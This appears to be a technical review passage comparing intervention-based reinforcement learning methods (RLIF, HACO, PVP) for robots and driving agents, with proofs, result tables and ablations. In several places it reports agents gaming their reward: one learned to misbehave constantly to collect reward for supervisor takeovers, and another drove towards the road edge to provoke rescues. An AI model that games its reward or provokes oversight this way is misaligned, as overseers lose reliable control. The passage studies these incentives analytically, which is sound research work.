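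- The decision to take over must depend only on the current state and proposed action. Otherwise, the average reward for a proposal isn't a fixed number and the comparison between $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ fails. Reaction time and inattention both break this assumption. Zhang and colleagues drop it in their own formulation and let the probability depend on the history of the interaction.

The second assumption is more demanding than it looks. Under the formula for the simulated supervisor, an agent that perfectly copies a terrible expert never proposes anything worse than the expert's action, so the only takeovers it experiences are the 5% of false alarms, as with an excellent agent. Avoiding takeovers from such a supervisor therefore can't guarantee better performance than the expert's.

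The proof avoids this problem by using a stricter supervisor, who also takes over when the proposal is worse than the *reference policy's* action by more than $\delta$. But the supervisor must still have no reason to interrupt the expert, so the expert can't be more than $\delta$ worse than the reference policy in any state. If the expert is weak and the reference is strong, $\delta$ has to be large, because $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ must be at least $V^{\text{ref}} - V^{\text{exp}}$. When actions are steering angles or motor torques, two policies almost never choose the same one, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1. The second term of the bound is then about as large as the gap between the reference and the expert, and the theorem guarantees little more than the expert's own performance. The claim that RLIF can far exceed a weak supervisor therefore depends on the experiments.

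Luo and colleagues derive a matching bound for DAgger, with only the expert's shortfall in the first term:

$$V^{*} - V^{\tilde\pi} \;\le\; V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The RLIF paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. The intuition is reasonable, since DAgger can learn only from what the expert does, while RLIF can also use a supervisor's better judgement about when to step in. The argument is weaker as a proof, because both formulas are upper limits on how far a method can fall short, and a smaller limit doesn't mean that the method performs better. The policy in the DAgger bound also maximises a takeover reward, with the expert as its own reference, whereas DAgger itself fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning.

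For a finite set of states, some algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for the takeover reward with no more samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, than it would need with the true task reward. The proof uses a cautious form of value iteration that subtracts a margin for uncertainty. RLPD works differently, so the result shows that the labels are informative enough in principle but does not establish how many takeovers RLPD needs.

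### Results in simulation

Luo and colleagues ran three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot hand with 24 joints turns a pen to a target orientation, and the score is the percentage of successes. In the other two, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper must move forward, and a score of 100 matches a reference expert. They tested each task with supervisors of three different strengths. Training lasted 100 rounds of five attempts each, with a discount factor of 0.99.

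One version of RLIF used the value-based supervisor described above, and another used a supervisor who took over at random moments. HG-DAgger learned from the same experts' corrections. The scores are averages, with the reported spread after the ± sign.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen | 90% | 88.47 ± 3.06 | 42.87 ± 12.86 | 73.47 ± 6.19 |
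| Pen | 40% | 80.87 ± 6.01 | 34.13 ± 10.32 | 60 ± 3.58 |
| Pen | 10% | 64.04 ± 17.59 | 28.33 ± 4.43 | 28.53 ± 7.66 |
| Walker | 110% | 108.99 ± 5.28 | 106.51 ± 0.47 | 53.55 ± 9.76 |
| Walker | 70% | 99.66 ± 5.9 | 75.62 ± 50.02 | 44.75 ± 3.46 |
| Walker | 20% | 102.85 ± 2.26 | 19.11 ± 24.08 | 11.94 ± 0.88 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109.17 ± 0.16 | 93.76 ± 7.87 | 80.3 ± 14.74 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.42 ± 0.62 | 103.9 ± 10.28 | 40.66 ± 3.35 |
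| Hopper | 15% | 108.01 ± 0.64 | 75.12 ± 28.95 | 25.2 ± 3.58 |

The difference was most striking for the walker with the 20% expert, where RLIF reached 102.85 with value-based takeovers but only 19.11, about the expert's own level, with random ones. The expert and the learning algorithm were the same in both cases, so the information in the timing probably explains most of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because value-based takeovers became rarer as the agent improved, while the random supervisor kept intervening at a fixed rate and adding poor walking to the dataset.

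HG-DAgger scored 11.94 in the same setting. A policy that imitated demonstrations without any corrections scored 44.46 on the walker, so bad corrections were apparently worse than none. RLIF's advantage shrinks when the expert is good. In one version of the walker test, with the 110% expert and random takeovers on 85% of steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.7, slightly higher than RLIF.

Random takeovers sometimes worked well, as on the hopper, even though takeovers that are equally likely everywhere shouldn't favour any of the agent's actions over another. The imitation effect described earlier probably explains this. The dataset started with demonstrations from high-quality collections, 50 for the pen and the hopper and 10 for the walker, all with a reward of 0. Random takeovers penalise only the agent's own steps, so the learner does best by staying close to the demonstrations and the supervisor's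 actions. The value-based results probably benefit from this too, which would help to explain why the walker beat its expert by so much. HG-DAgger also trained on these demonstrations before the corrections began, so it had the same head start.

Luo and colleagues tested how good the supervisor's judgement has to be by varying the reference value function on the walker while keeping the 20% expert. RLIF scored 33.55 with a reference at the 10% level, 66.8 at 60%, and the 102.85 in the table at 110%. Even a strong expert didn't fully make up for poor judgement. With the 110% expert and the 10% reference, the average was 78.9 and the spread nearly 50 points, so some runs must have gone badly. The best results therefore come from a supervisor whose value function already contains a lot of knowledge about the task. A person may have that knowledge, but the simulated supervisor has it by design.

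The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. Luo and colleagues tried the same kinds of takeover with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm designed for fixed datasets. With value-based takeovers on the hopper, IQL averaged 26.89, compared with 108.53 for RLPD. On the walker, IQL averaged 38.45 with value-based takeovers and 50.42 with random ones. The labels are easy to add to any off-policy algorithm, but these results give little reason to expect every such algorithm to learn well from them.

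On real robots, the comparison with HG-DAgger may also depend on how long training lasts. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), HG-DAgger did noticeably better in the first ten minutes than the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with, although earlier reports had led the researchers to expect the opposite. Copying a correction improves the policy immediately, whereas a value network first has to learn which actions lead to penalties.

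### The grid world and the robots

Luo and colleagues used a 6-by-6 grid world to test the labels without the difficulties of deep learning. The agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one along a particular route. Each square on the route had a reward between −0.1 and 0, and every other square had one between −1 and −0.1. The value-based supervisor knew these rewards, but the learner did not. Each round added five attempts with takeovers, and value iteration then computed the values exactly.

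After 20 rounds, the learned actions matched the best ones along the whole route. The learned values differed from the true values, as expected, because the learned values measure future takeovers rather than progress on the task. Both sets of values lead to the same behaviour in a grid with a single correct route and a supervisor who objects when the agent leaves it.

In two tests, a human supervised a real robot arm that worked from camera images. In the first, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In the second, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. The supervisor took control of the arm by touching a 3D mouse. The dataset for each task started with five deliberately imperfect demonstrations.

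After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation, the arm inserted the peg in 20 out of 20 trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 out of 20. These are good results for so little training, although 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

The robot tests are the best evidence that RLIF can learn from when a real person takes over, but they don't test how far back the penalty can reach. The arm took ten steps per second and each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so a mistake was never more than 50 steps before the takeover. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty keeps most of its size over 50 steps.

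## Charging a cost at the first step of a takeover: HACO

HACO puts a cost on the action the supervisor blocked, whereas RLIF penalises the last action the agent carried out before the takeover. In the kerb example, HACO's cost falls on steering into the kerb, not on driving straight one step earlier. HACO also depends more on how well the supervisor drives, because it ranks each of the supervisor's actions above whatever the agent proposed at that moment.

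Li and colleagues developed HACO for driving and presented it at ICLR in 2022. It grew out of Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), which Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) described in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. EGPO used a trained driving policy as the supervisor, with a designed reward and a limit on the number of takeover steps. HACO uses a human supervisor, drops the reward and replaces the limit with a cost.

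### The three parts of the objective

HACO trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $Q$ is a proxy for action value, learned from the supervisor's behaviour instead of from a task reward. $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are, and $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the expected discounted sum of future takeover costs.

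The proxy value starts from a comparison between the overridden action $a_n$ and the supervisor's action $a_h$. HACO minimises

$$I\,\left[\,Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\,\right]$$

where $I$ is the takeover flag. This lowers the value of the overridden action and raises the value of the supervisor's. The comparison doesn't need the missing next state, so HACO can learn from row 4 of the braking log that holding speed at 30 metres was worse than braking hard.

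The comparison covers only a single state. To carry values back to earlier states, HACO adds a TD term for the executed action $\hat a_t$, with the reward left out:

$$\left(y - Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\right)^2, \qquad y = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\,Q(s_{t+1},a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\,\right]$$

This is a policy-average backup.

For the supervisor's action, the squared term pulls the value towards $y$ while the comparison pushes it up, and in a lookup table the two balance at $y + 0.5$. For an overridden action that the car never executes, only the comparison applies, and it pushes the value down without limit. A neural network slows the fall because similar actions share parameters, but the formula sets no lower bound. The formula also shows no coefficient on the comparison, though the published settings include a "CQL loss temperature" of 10, named after conservative Q-learning,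 the method the comparison comes from. If that number is the coefficient, the value of the supervisor's action settles at $y + 5$.

The entropy part is the average of $-\log \pi$, scaled by $\alpha$. With two possible actions, it is 0.69 before scaling if the policy chooses each half the time, and 0.20 if it chooses one 95% of the time. This bonus encourages the agent to try different actions where the supervisor lets it drive. Li and colleagues argue that without this exploration the agent would rarely visit states with a high proxy value, so little of that value could spread to earlier states. The bonus is also part of $y$, so TD learning passes it back too, and states that lead to varied driving gain some value.

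The third part has its own TD equation:

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t) = C(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{\text{int}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\right]$$

Here $C$ is the takeover cost of a single step, and the next action again comes from the current policy. This is the closest counterpart to RLIF's value function, with the sign reversed. The old penalties that could mislead RLIF in the kerb example are less of a problem, because driving straight at step 7 has an expected cost only while the current policy would still steer into the kerb at step 8.

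The policy objective weights $Q$ and $Q^{\text{int}}$ equally, although nothing fixes the scale of $Q$. Gaps in this proxy value can keep growing during training, while the cost of a single takeover never exceeds 2. EGPO, by contrast, adjusted the weight on its takeover cost during training.

### When the cost applies and how large it is

The cost is nonzero only at the first step of a takeover. After that, the supervisor is already in control, so the agent's later proposals can't have caused the takeover. As in RLIF, the length of a takeover doesn't change its cost, but two short takeovers have a higher total cost than one long one if the agent's proposal is equally bad at the start of each. The comparison in the proxy value, however, applies at every step of the takeover.

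At onset, the size of the cost depends on how far the agent's action points away from the supervisor's:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two actions in the same direction, 0 for actions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cost therefore runs from 0 to 2. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers, the first for steering and the second for the pedals, where a pedal value of 1 is full throttle and −1 is full braking. The supervisor brakes hard in a straight line, so the supervisor's action is (0, −1).

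| Agent's proposal | Steering | Pedal | Cosine | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold speed with light throttle | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 2 |
| Steer without braking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brake weakly and steer slightly | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Brake weakly | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The car that brakes weakly incurs zero cost because cosine similarity ignores magnitude. If braking force is proportional to the pedal number, this car would slow from 20 to about 19 m/s before it hit the queue 30 metres ahead. Only the proxy value can train it to brake harder, by ranking the supervisor's full braking above the car's weak braking. The cost is also erratic for small actions. A steering wobble of 0.1 adds 0.29 to the cost of weak braking but only 0.005 to the cost of hard braking. For an action of exactly zero, the formula divides by zero.

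Li and colleagues chose this cost because they found that takeovers usually lag behind the fault, so the agent may already be correcting itself when the takeover begins. A constant cost of 1 would then penalize the correction as if it were the fault. The cosine cost is small or zero if the agent is already steering and braking the way the supervisor does.

This prevents one kind of wrong blame, but it doesn't find the right action to blame. If the agent proposes hard braking at step 4 of the braking log, the cosine cost is 0, so TD learning has no cost to pass back, and holding speed at steps 1 to 3 gets no blame from this takeover. RLIF would still give step 3 a reward of −1 and pass part of it back. The cosine cost discards the timing of the takeover when the supervisor was late and the agent had begun to recover.

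### How long an early mistake stays expensive

In the corridor, the supervisor takes over at $s_3$, so HACO charges its cost there. Suppose the agent habitually proposes an action at $s_3$ that costs 1. Either action at $s_2$ then has an expected cost of 0.9, and either action at $s_1$ has 0.81. At $s_0$, fast has an expected cost of 0.729 and slow has 0. As with RLIF, all the blame falls on choosing fast.

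The expected cost of fast depends on what the agent proposes at $s_3$. If it proposes the action that incurs the cost only half the time, the expected cost falls to about 0.36. If it always proposes what the supervisor would do, the expected cost falls to 0, and $Q^{\text{int}}$ becomes the same for fast and slow.

Whether that is right depends on why the supervisor takes over. If the corrected action makes the car safe without help, the agent could have avoided the takeover at $s_3$, and *fast* deserves no blame for it. But the supervisor might take over from any car that arrives at $s_3$ too fast, because even the best action there is an emergency stop. The agent can then avoid the cost by proposing the emergency stop itself, but the takeovers continue. With RLIF, *fast* would keep its value of −0.81 for as long as the takeovers continued.

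The proxy value can even make the agent prefer to enter fast, because that leads to a state in which the supervisor has demonstrated an action. If we leave out the entropy bonus, weight the comparison by 1, and assume that nothing after $s_3$ counts, the supervisor's action at $s_3$ has a value of 0.5. Once the agent has learned to propose that action, TD learning passes the 0.5 back, and fast at $s_0$ has a value of 0.5 × 0.729, or about 0.36. Slow led to no takeover, so its value is still 0.

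In a real run, the supervisor also takes over on other routes and a network spreads values between similar states, so the effect may be less clear. The two methods still teach the agent different things from the braking log. RLIF trains it to avoid the emergency. HACO gives earlier actions a cost as long as the agent still responds badly at 30 metres, but it most directly trains the agent to brake hard at that point, as HG-DAgger does.

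### Which action carries the cost

The equation for $Q^{\text{int}}$ writes the action as $a_t$, which at takeover onset could mean either the proposed or the executed action. If $a_t$ were the executed action, the cost in row 4 would apply to the supervisor's hard braking, and the policy would learn to avoid the action that saved the car.

The rest of the paper points to the agent's action. The pseudocode computes the cost for $a_{n,t}$, the agent's proposal, while the TD term for the proxy value uses the executed action. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which combines human feedback with physics knowledge for driving, keeps both the onset rule and the cosine cost and defines the cost value on the agent's action, though this is only a later method's notation. Anyone who reuses HACO's code should check which action the cost network receives during a takeover, because giving it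 the human's action by mistake would teach the agent to avoid the human's correction.

Using the agent's action creates another mismatch, because the update for row 4 pairs "hold speed" with a next state that the supervisor's braking produced. This pairing misrepresents what holding speed does, but it correctly records what happened during supervised training, where the agent proposed to hold its speed, the supervisor braked, and the car ended up 21 metres from the queue. On this reading, $Q^{\text{int}}$ estimates future takeover costs assuming that the supervisor will keep stepping in. Two bad proposals that differ equally in direction from the supervisor's action can then have the same cost if the rescues work equally well, even if one would have scraped a kerb and the other would have killed someone.

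The onset rule adds contradictory labels. Suppose a takeover begins 21 metres from the queue in one drive, where the agent proposes to hold its speed and receives a cost of 2. In four other drives, the supervisor is already in control at that point, and the same proposal receives a cost of 0. The average immediate cost is 0.4. The network can't separate the cases unless its input shows who is in control, and the observations that Li and colleagues list cover the car, its route and its surroundings, but not the takeover flag. The proxy value comparison still ranks the supervisor's braking above the agent's proposal in all five drives. Averaging dilutes only the cost, and the dilution gets worse as takeovers get longer.

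### The driving experiments

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The car had to reach a destination using steering, throttle and brake. One person supervised each run, and could press a paddle to take over and drive with a steering wheel and pedals. Training used 50 scenes, and the trained car then drove alone in 50 others.

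Each run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The supervisor drove for an average of 8,316 of those steps, a little over a quarter. The trained car reached its destination in 83% of test drives, with a spread of 4 percentage points over three runs. A human expert reached the destination in 98%.

| Method | Steps of data | Collisions in training | Test success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 |
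| Soft actor-critic with a designed reward | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 |
| Plain imitation | 36,000 | none | 0.01 |

HACO matched the best conventional reinforcement learning method with about a thirtieth of the data and a hundredth of the collisions. The comparison also included two imitation methods, HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression, which gives extra weight to the supervisor's corrections. Each ran only once and started from 30,000 steps of recorded driving, whereas HACO started with none. The large gap between the two imitation methods suggests that such methods depend heavily on how much weight they give to a small number of corrections. HACO's lead over HG-DAgger is therefore weak evidence about credit assignment in particular.

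In CARLA, a more detailed simulator, HACO trained in one town from overhead images and drove in another. It succeeded in 35% of test drives after 8,000 steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had the same success rate after 500,000 steps, with about seven times as many collisions. This suggests that HACO learns quickly, but a 35% success rate is still low.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps while the supervisor is present:

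$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\,\epsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how often the supervisor's own actions are unsafe, $\kappa$ limits how many unsafe proposals the supervisor lets through, and $K'$ measures the range of actions the supervisor tolerates. The last term is printed with $\epsilon^2$, but the preceding lines of the proof support only $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K' = 1$ and $\epsilon = \kappa = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.2 as printed and about 10 as derived. Either way, the bound covers safety during training, not how well the car drives alone afterwards.

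Cars trained with HACO drove more cautiously than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, moving slowly and often giving way at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who usually slowed the car to rescue it. Their explanation fits the corridor calculation, in which HACO learns to perform the rescue as well as to avoid needing one.

### What happens without each part

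Li and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time. The return in this table measures progress, speed and arrival, and the agent never saw it during training.

| Version | Test return | Collisions per test drive | Test success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full HACO | 349 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Rarer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 0.397 |
| Constant cost of 1 | 23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| No takeover cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

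Most of these ablations were single runs with one person supervising. The differences are far larger than the spread between full HACO runs, but a single run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the part that changed.

Without a takeover cost, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. Li and colleagues explain that it had learned to make the supervisor take over, because takeovers raise the proxy value, and in the test nobody rescued it. They say the proxy value belongs to the mixture of agent and supervisor rather than to the agent alone. But the TD target takes its next action from the agent's policy, so if the agent would still drive off the road at the boundary, a low value should pass back to its earlier actions. The observed behaviour could still arise if the network spreads the high value of the supervisor's actions to similar actions proposed by the agent, but the experiment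 doesn't test for this.

With a constant cost, the car never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to badly timed takeovers. If the supervisor sometimes takes over when the agent is already acting correctly, a constant cost penalises good and bad proposals alike, and the agent can avoid it only by staying away from places where takeovers happen, as a stationary car does. RLIF uses a constant penalty successfully, so this result doesn't show that such penalties fail in general. But RLIF penalises an executed action and has no proxy value, so the two tests differ in more than the size of the penalty.

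In the remaining test, the supervisor took over less often and kept control for longer each time, and the success rate fell from 83% to 39.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the sparser cost signal. Longer takeovers also add more of the zero-cost labels for bad proposals described above and give the agent fewer chances to try recovering on its own. A single run can't separate these explanations, but all of them are reasons for the supervisor to hand back control soon after the danger has passed.

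## Setting action values directly: Proxy Value Propagation

PVP drops HACO's separate takeover cost and uses a single value function. During a takeover, it sets the value of the supervisor's action to +1 and the value of the overridden action to −1, and TD learning derives the values of all other actions from these. Peng and colleagues presented the method at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. They designed it to fix faults they had seen in HACO, whose agents drove jerkily, forgot what the supervisor had taught them and struggled to learn rare but essential behaviours.

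The labels rank the two actions at the moment of a takeover. For earlier actions, they can have the opposite effect of RLIF's penalty. In the corridor, PVP ends up favouring the choice that led to the takeover.

### The labels and the loss

In the braking log, PVP labels rows 4 and 5. At 30 metres, braking hard gets +1 and holding speed gets −1. At 21 metres, braking hard gets +1 and braking gently gets −1. Rows 1 to 3 have no labels. The label loss measures how far the value network is from these targets:

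$$J^{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h}\left[\,(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\,\right]$$

Here $a_h$ is the supervisor's action, $a_n$ is the overridden one, and $\mathcal{B}_h$ is a replay buffer that holds only takeover steps. A second buffer, $\mathcal{B}_n$, holds the steps the agent drove itself. The TD loss applies to the executed actions in both:

$$J^{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h \cup \mathcal{B}_n}\left[\,\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right)^2\,\right]$$

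$\hat{Q}$ is the target network. The formula has no reward term, so the value of an unlabelled action is the value of the best action in the next state, discounted by one step. PVP minimises $J^{\text{PV}} + J^{\text{TD}}$ and trains the policy to choose the actions with the highest values.

Multiplying out the squares in the label loss gives

$$Q(s,a_n)^2 + Q(s,a_h)^2 + 2 + 2\left[\,Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\,\right]$$

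The bracketed term is the comparison that HACO takes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm that counters overestimated values when learning from a fixed dataset. PVP adds the two squared terms, which penalise large values of either sign, so the overridden action's value stops at −1 instead of falling without limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* also trains action values on human corrections, but it uses a margin between actions and, unlike PVP, keeps a rough task reward.

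If the agent proposes exactly what the supervisor does, the two labels cancel and the label loss pulls the value towards 0. So if a supervisor takes over and brakes hard just as the agent finally does the same, the takeover does little harm to the learned value of braking. But if the two actions differ slightly, the network has to fit +1 and −1 to nearly identical actions, and a good proposal can end up with a low value.

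As in HACO, when a takeover begins, the label is applied to the action the agent proposed at that step. The screen showed the agent's proposed move before the supervisor decided only in MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles. Peng and colleagues found that the driving tasks left no time for this, so in those tasks the −1 is applied to a proposal the supervisor never saw.

### Two buffers and a steady hand

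HACO samples all its data uniformly, so its batches contain a smaller share of takeover steps as the agent improves and takeovers become rarer. If 1,000 of 40,000 stored steps come from takeovers, a batch of 100 contains two or three of them on average. PVP keeps takeover steps in a separate buffer and draws half of every batch from it, so a batch of 100 always contains 50. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the supervisor demonstrates pulling away from a standstill several times, but each demonstration is short, and an agent that rarely samples those steps can lose the skill again.

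PVP also removes randomness from the agent's actions. For steering and pedals, it builds on TD3, a continuous-control algorithm with a deterministic policy, and for discrete moves, on DQN without the usual random exploration. Peng and colleagues did this because supervisors found noisy agents exhausting to watch and correct. As a result, the agent explores less and depends more on the supervisor to show it better actions.

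The labels also require the supervisor to act consistently. If a MiniGrid agent fails, the notes to the official code, metadriverse's *pvp*, recommend demonstrating the same behaviour every time, for example by always circling the room counterclockwise. The agent sees only a small patch of the grid and has no memory, so if the supervisor turns left on one visit and right on the next, the same move from the same view can receive both a +1 and a −1.

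### Why Peng and colleagues label values instead of rewards

A simpler design, with rewards of +1 for the supervisor's actions and −1 for the overridden ones, would work only for the supervisor's actions. The car carried those out, so the log contains the next state that a TD update needs. The log has no next state for an overridden action, so the update can't use the −1.

In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues used only a reward of +1 for every step the supervisor drove. The agent learned nothing useful, however much the supervisor helped. Instead, it learned to misbehave constantly, because it collected the most reward when the supervisor had to keep driving. They give no figures for this experiment, but the incentive follows directly from the reward.

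Setting values directly avoids both problems. The −1 becomes a target for the network's output that can be set without a next state, and the supervisor's steps no longer earn rewards that accumulate.

### What spreads backward

Peng and colleagues say that TD learning propagates the labelled values to the rest of the data, but don't work through an example. The following figures come from applying PVP's loss to the invented corridor, with the same discount factor of 0.9, and are not experimental results.

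The supervisor takes over at $s_3$, where the supervisor's action has a value of +1 and the overridden action has −1. Suppose for now that the labels hold exactly. The values of the earlier actions then depend on which action the backup uses at $s_3$:

| State | Action | Backup uses the supervisor's action | Backup uses the overridden action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s_2$ | brake or hold | 0.9 | −0.9 |
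| $s_1$ | brake or hold | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| $s_0$ | fast | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| $s_0$ | slow | 0 | 0 |

The published formula takes a maximum over actions, so it uses the value of the supervisor's action. Fast is then worth 0.729, whereas under RLIF it was worth −0.81. Slow is worth 0 because it never leads to a label. PVP therefore passes credit from the supervisor's good action back to the mistake that made it necessary.

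In place of this maximum, TD3 uses the value of the action chosen by the policy network, or actor. While the actor still picks the overridden action at $s_3$, the values in the last column apply and fast is correctly blamed. But PVP trains the actor to prefer the supervisor's action, and once it does, the sign flips, so entering fast is blamed only until the agent has learned the correction.

The same happens in the braking log. Once the agent has learned to brake hard at 30 metres, it gives holding speed at 40 metres a high value, because that leads to a state where braking hard is highly valued. Nothing in these labels favours braking gently at 60 metres.

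### How the TD loss weakens the +1

The supervisor's action doesn't keep its full value of +1, because the car executed it and the TD loss applies to it too. If $y$ is the discounted value of the next state and the two losses have equal weight, the network minimises $(Q-1)^2 + (Q-y)^2$, and the value settles halfway between the targets:

$$Q(s,a_h) = \frac{1+y}{2}$$

Nothing after $s_3$ counts, so $y$ is 0 there and the supervisor's action is worth 0.5. The value of fast falls from 0.729 to about 0.36, the same as its proxy value in HACO. Read literally, the formula gives the label more weight, because only half of the TD batch comes from takeovers. The supervisor's action would then be worth 0.67 and fast 0.49. In both cases, fast still has a higher value than slow.

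The overridden action has no TD target, so its value stays at −1.

In a longer takeover, most of the supervisor's actions lead to states with another +1 label, which keeps $y$ high. With the discount factor of 0.99 from PVP's experiments, the last action of the takeover is worth 0.5, the one before it 0.75 and the one before that 0.87. The values of earlier actions level off at 0.99. Early in training, $y$ lowers the value of the supervisor's actions more. If the actor would still choose an overridden action in the next state, $y$ is −0.99 and the supervisor's action is worth almost nothing.

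### Why the agents did not seek takeovers

If a takeover raises the values of the actions before it, we would expect an agent to learn to get into situations that prompt takeovers. HACO's agent drove at the edge of the road when Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost. PVP has no such cost, yet its agents drove well without human help. Several differences between the two methods may explain this.

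One is the size of the incentive. The table gives the value of the supervisor's first action in takeovers of different lengths, calculated from the formulas with a discount factor of 0.99. The calculation ignores everything after the takeover and assumes that the agent has learned the supervisor's actions. The HACO column leaves out the entropy bonus and gives the comparison a weight of 1.

| Length of takeover | Reward of +1 per supervised step | HACO's proxy value | PVP |
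| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0.99 |
| 50 steps | 39.5 | 19.7 | 0.99 |

With the failed reward, and with HACO's comparison, a long takeover is worth far more than a short one. In PVP, the value stops growing after a few steps, so the agent has little to gain from prolonging a takeover. In the corridor, however, fast still has a higher value than slow.

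The −1 label also discourages the agent from provoking takeovers. Under the failed reward, steering into the kerb had no negative label. PVP labels that proposed action −1 and shows the agent a better one in the same state. This covers the step where the takeover begins, but not an earlier choice such as entering fast.

The most important difference may be where the supervisors took over. Peng and colleagues advised participants to keep full control for the first one or two drives, and then to step in whenever they would have driven differently, even without danger. The +1 labels therefore covered ordinary driving as well as rescues. Suppose a participant entered the corridor slowly on one of those first drives while the agent proposed entering fast. Entering slowly gets a label of +1, and its value settles at 0.5. Entering fast gets a label of −1, but the agent's own fast entries pull its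 value towards 0.36. If the label and the pull have equal weight, entering fast is worth about −0.32, so the agent enters slowly. On this explanation, PVP learns to avoid the emergency because someone has demonstrated the safe choice, and it would not learn this from a supervisor who steps in only for emergencies.

The paper doesn't test any of these explanations, but it does test the trained agents without a supervisor, where an agent that relied on rescues would do badly. It also plots trajectories in which the supervisor drives less as training continues. These results make strong takeover-seeking unlikely in the reported runs. A milder preference for risky approaches could go unnoticed, because Peng and colleagues don't report the values of actions a few seconds before a takeover, or compare supervisors who intervene only in emergencies with supervisors who also demonstrate normal driving.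 PVP's agents crashed 0.90 times per test drive, compared with 0.39 for a human driver. Such a preference could contribute to this difference, but so could many other factors.

### Results in MetaDrive

The main test used the same simulator and the same numbers of training and test scenes as HACO's. Participants supervised with a keyboard. The simulator ran at ten steps per second, and a full session of 40,000 steps took about an hour.

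| Method | Steps driven by supervisor | Total steps | Crashes in training | Test success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.857 |
| PVP with a designed reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 30 | 0.755 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 0.465 |
| PVP without the TD loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 0.220 |
| HACO, rerun | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 0.139 |
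| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 0.045 |

TD3 with a designed reward succeeded in 70% of test drives after a million steps and about 1,740 crashes. PVP's result varied by 4 percentage points between runs, while the other rows in the table are each from a single run. Every score comes from the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy), which raises all the scores somewhat because some of the best will be lucky. PVP is no longer the group's strongest method early in training, since *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) reports higher success and fewer crashes than PVP after 10,000 steps.

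Without the TD loss, success fell from 86% to 22%, so PVP needs more than labels at the takeovers. The drop isn't evidence that PVP traces blame to earlier mistakes, because the TD loss also spreads credit. Removing the loss also leaves the value network with no training targets for the steps the agent drove itself, even though the policy still tries to maximise the values there.

Peng and colleagues also prove a bound like HACO's on unwanted actions during training. The bound is $(\kappa + \epsilon\psi)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ again limit how often the supervisor misses an unwanted action and how often the supervisor acts mistakenly, and $\psi$ is the share of steps under takeover. With $\kappa = \epsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the 37% takeover share from this test, the bound is about 0.14.

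### The HACO rerun

The 14% for HACO in this table is far below the 83% in HACO's own paper, but the two experiments differ in many ways. The rerun used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel and took 40,000 steps instead of 30,000. The supervisor drove for almost half of those steps, compared with a little over a quarter in the original. The 14% also comes from a single run instead of an average of three. Peng and colleagues list a CQL loss temperature of 1 for HACO instead of the original 10.

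They also tested both methods with other controls:

| Device | PVP success | Steps driven by PVP's supervisor | HACO success | Steps driven by HACO's supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering wheel | 0.808 | 10,300 | 0.355 | 21,200 |
| Gamepad | 0.920 | 7,400 | 0.000 | 28,400 |
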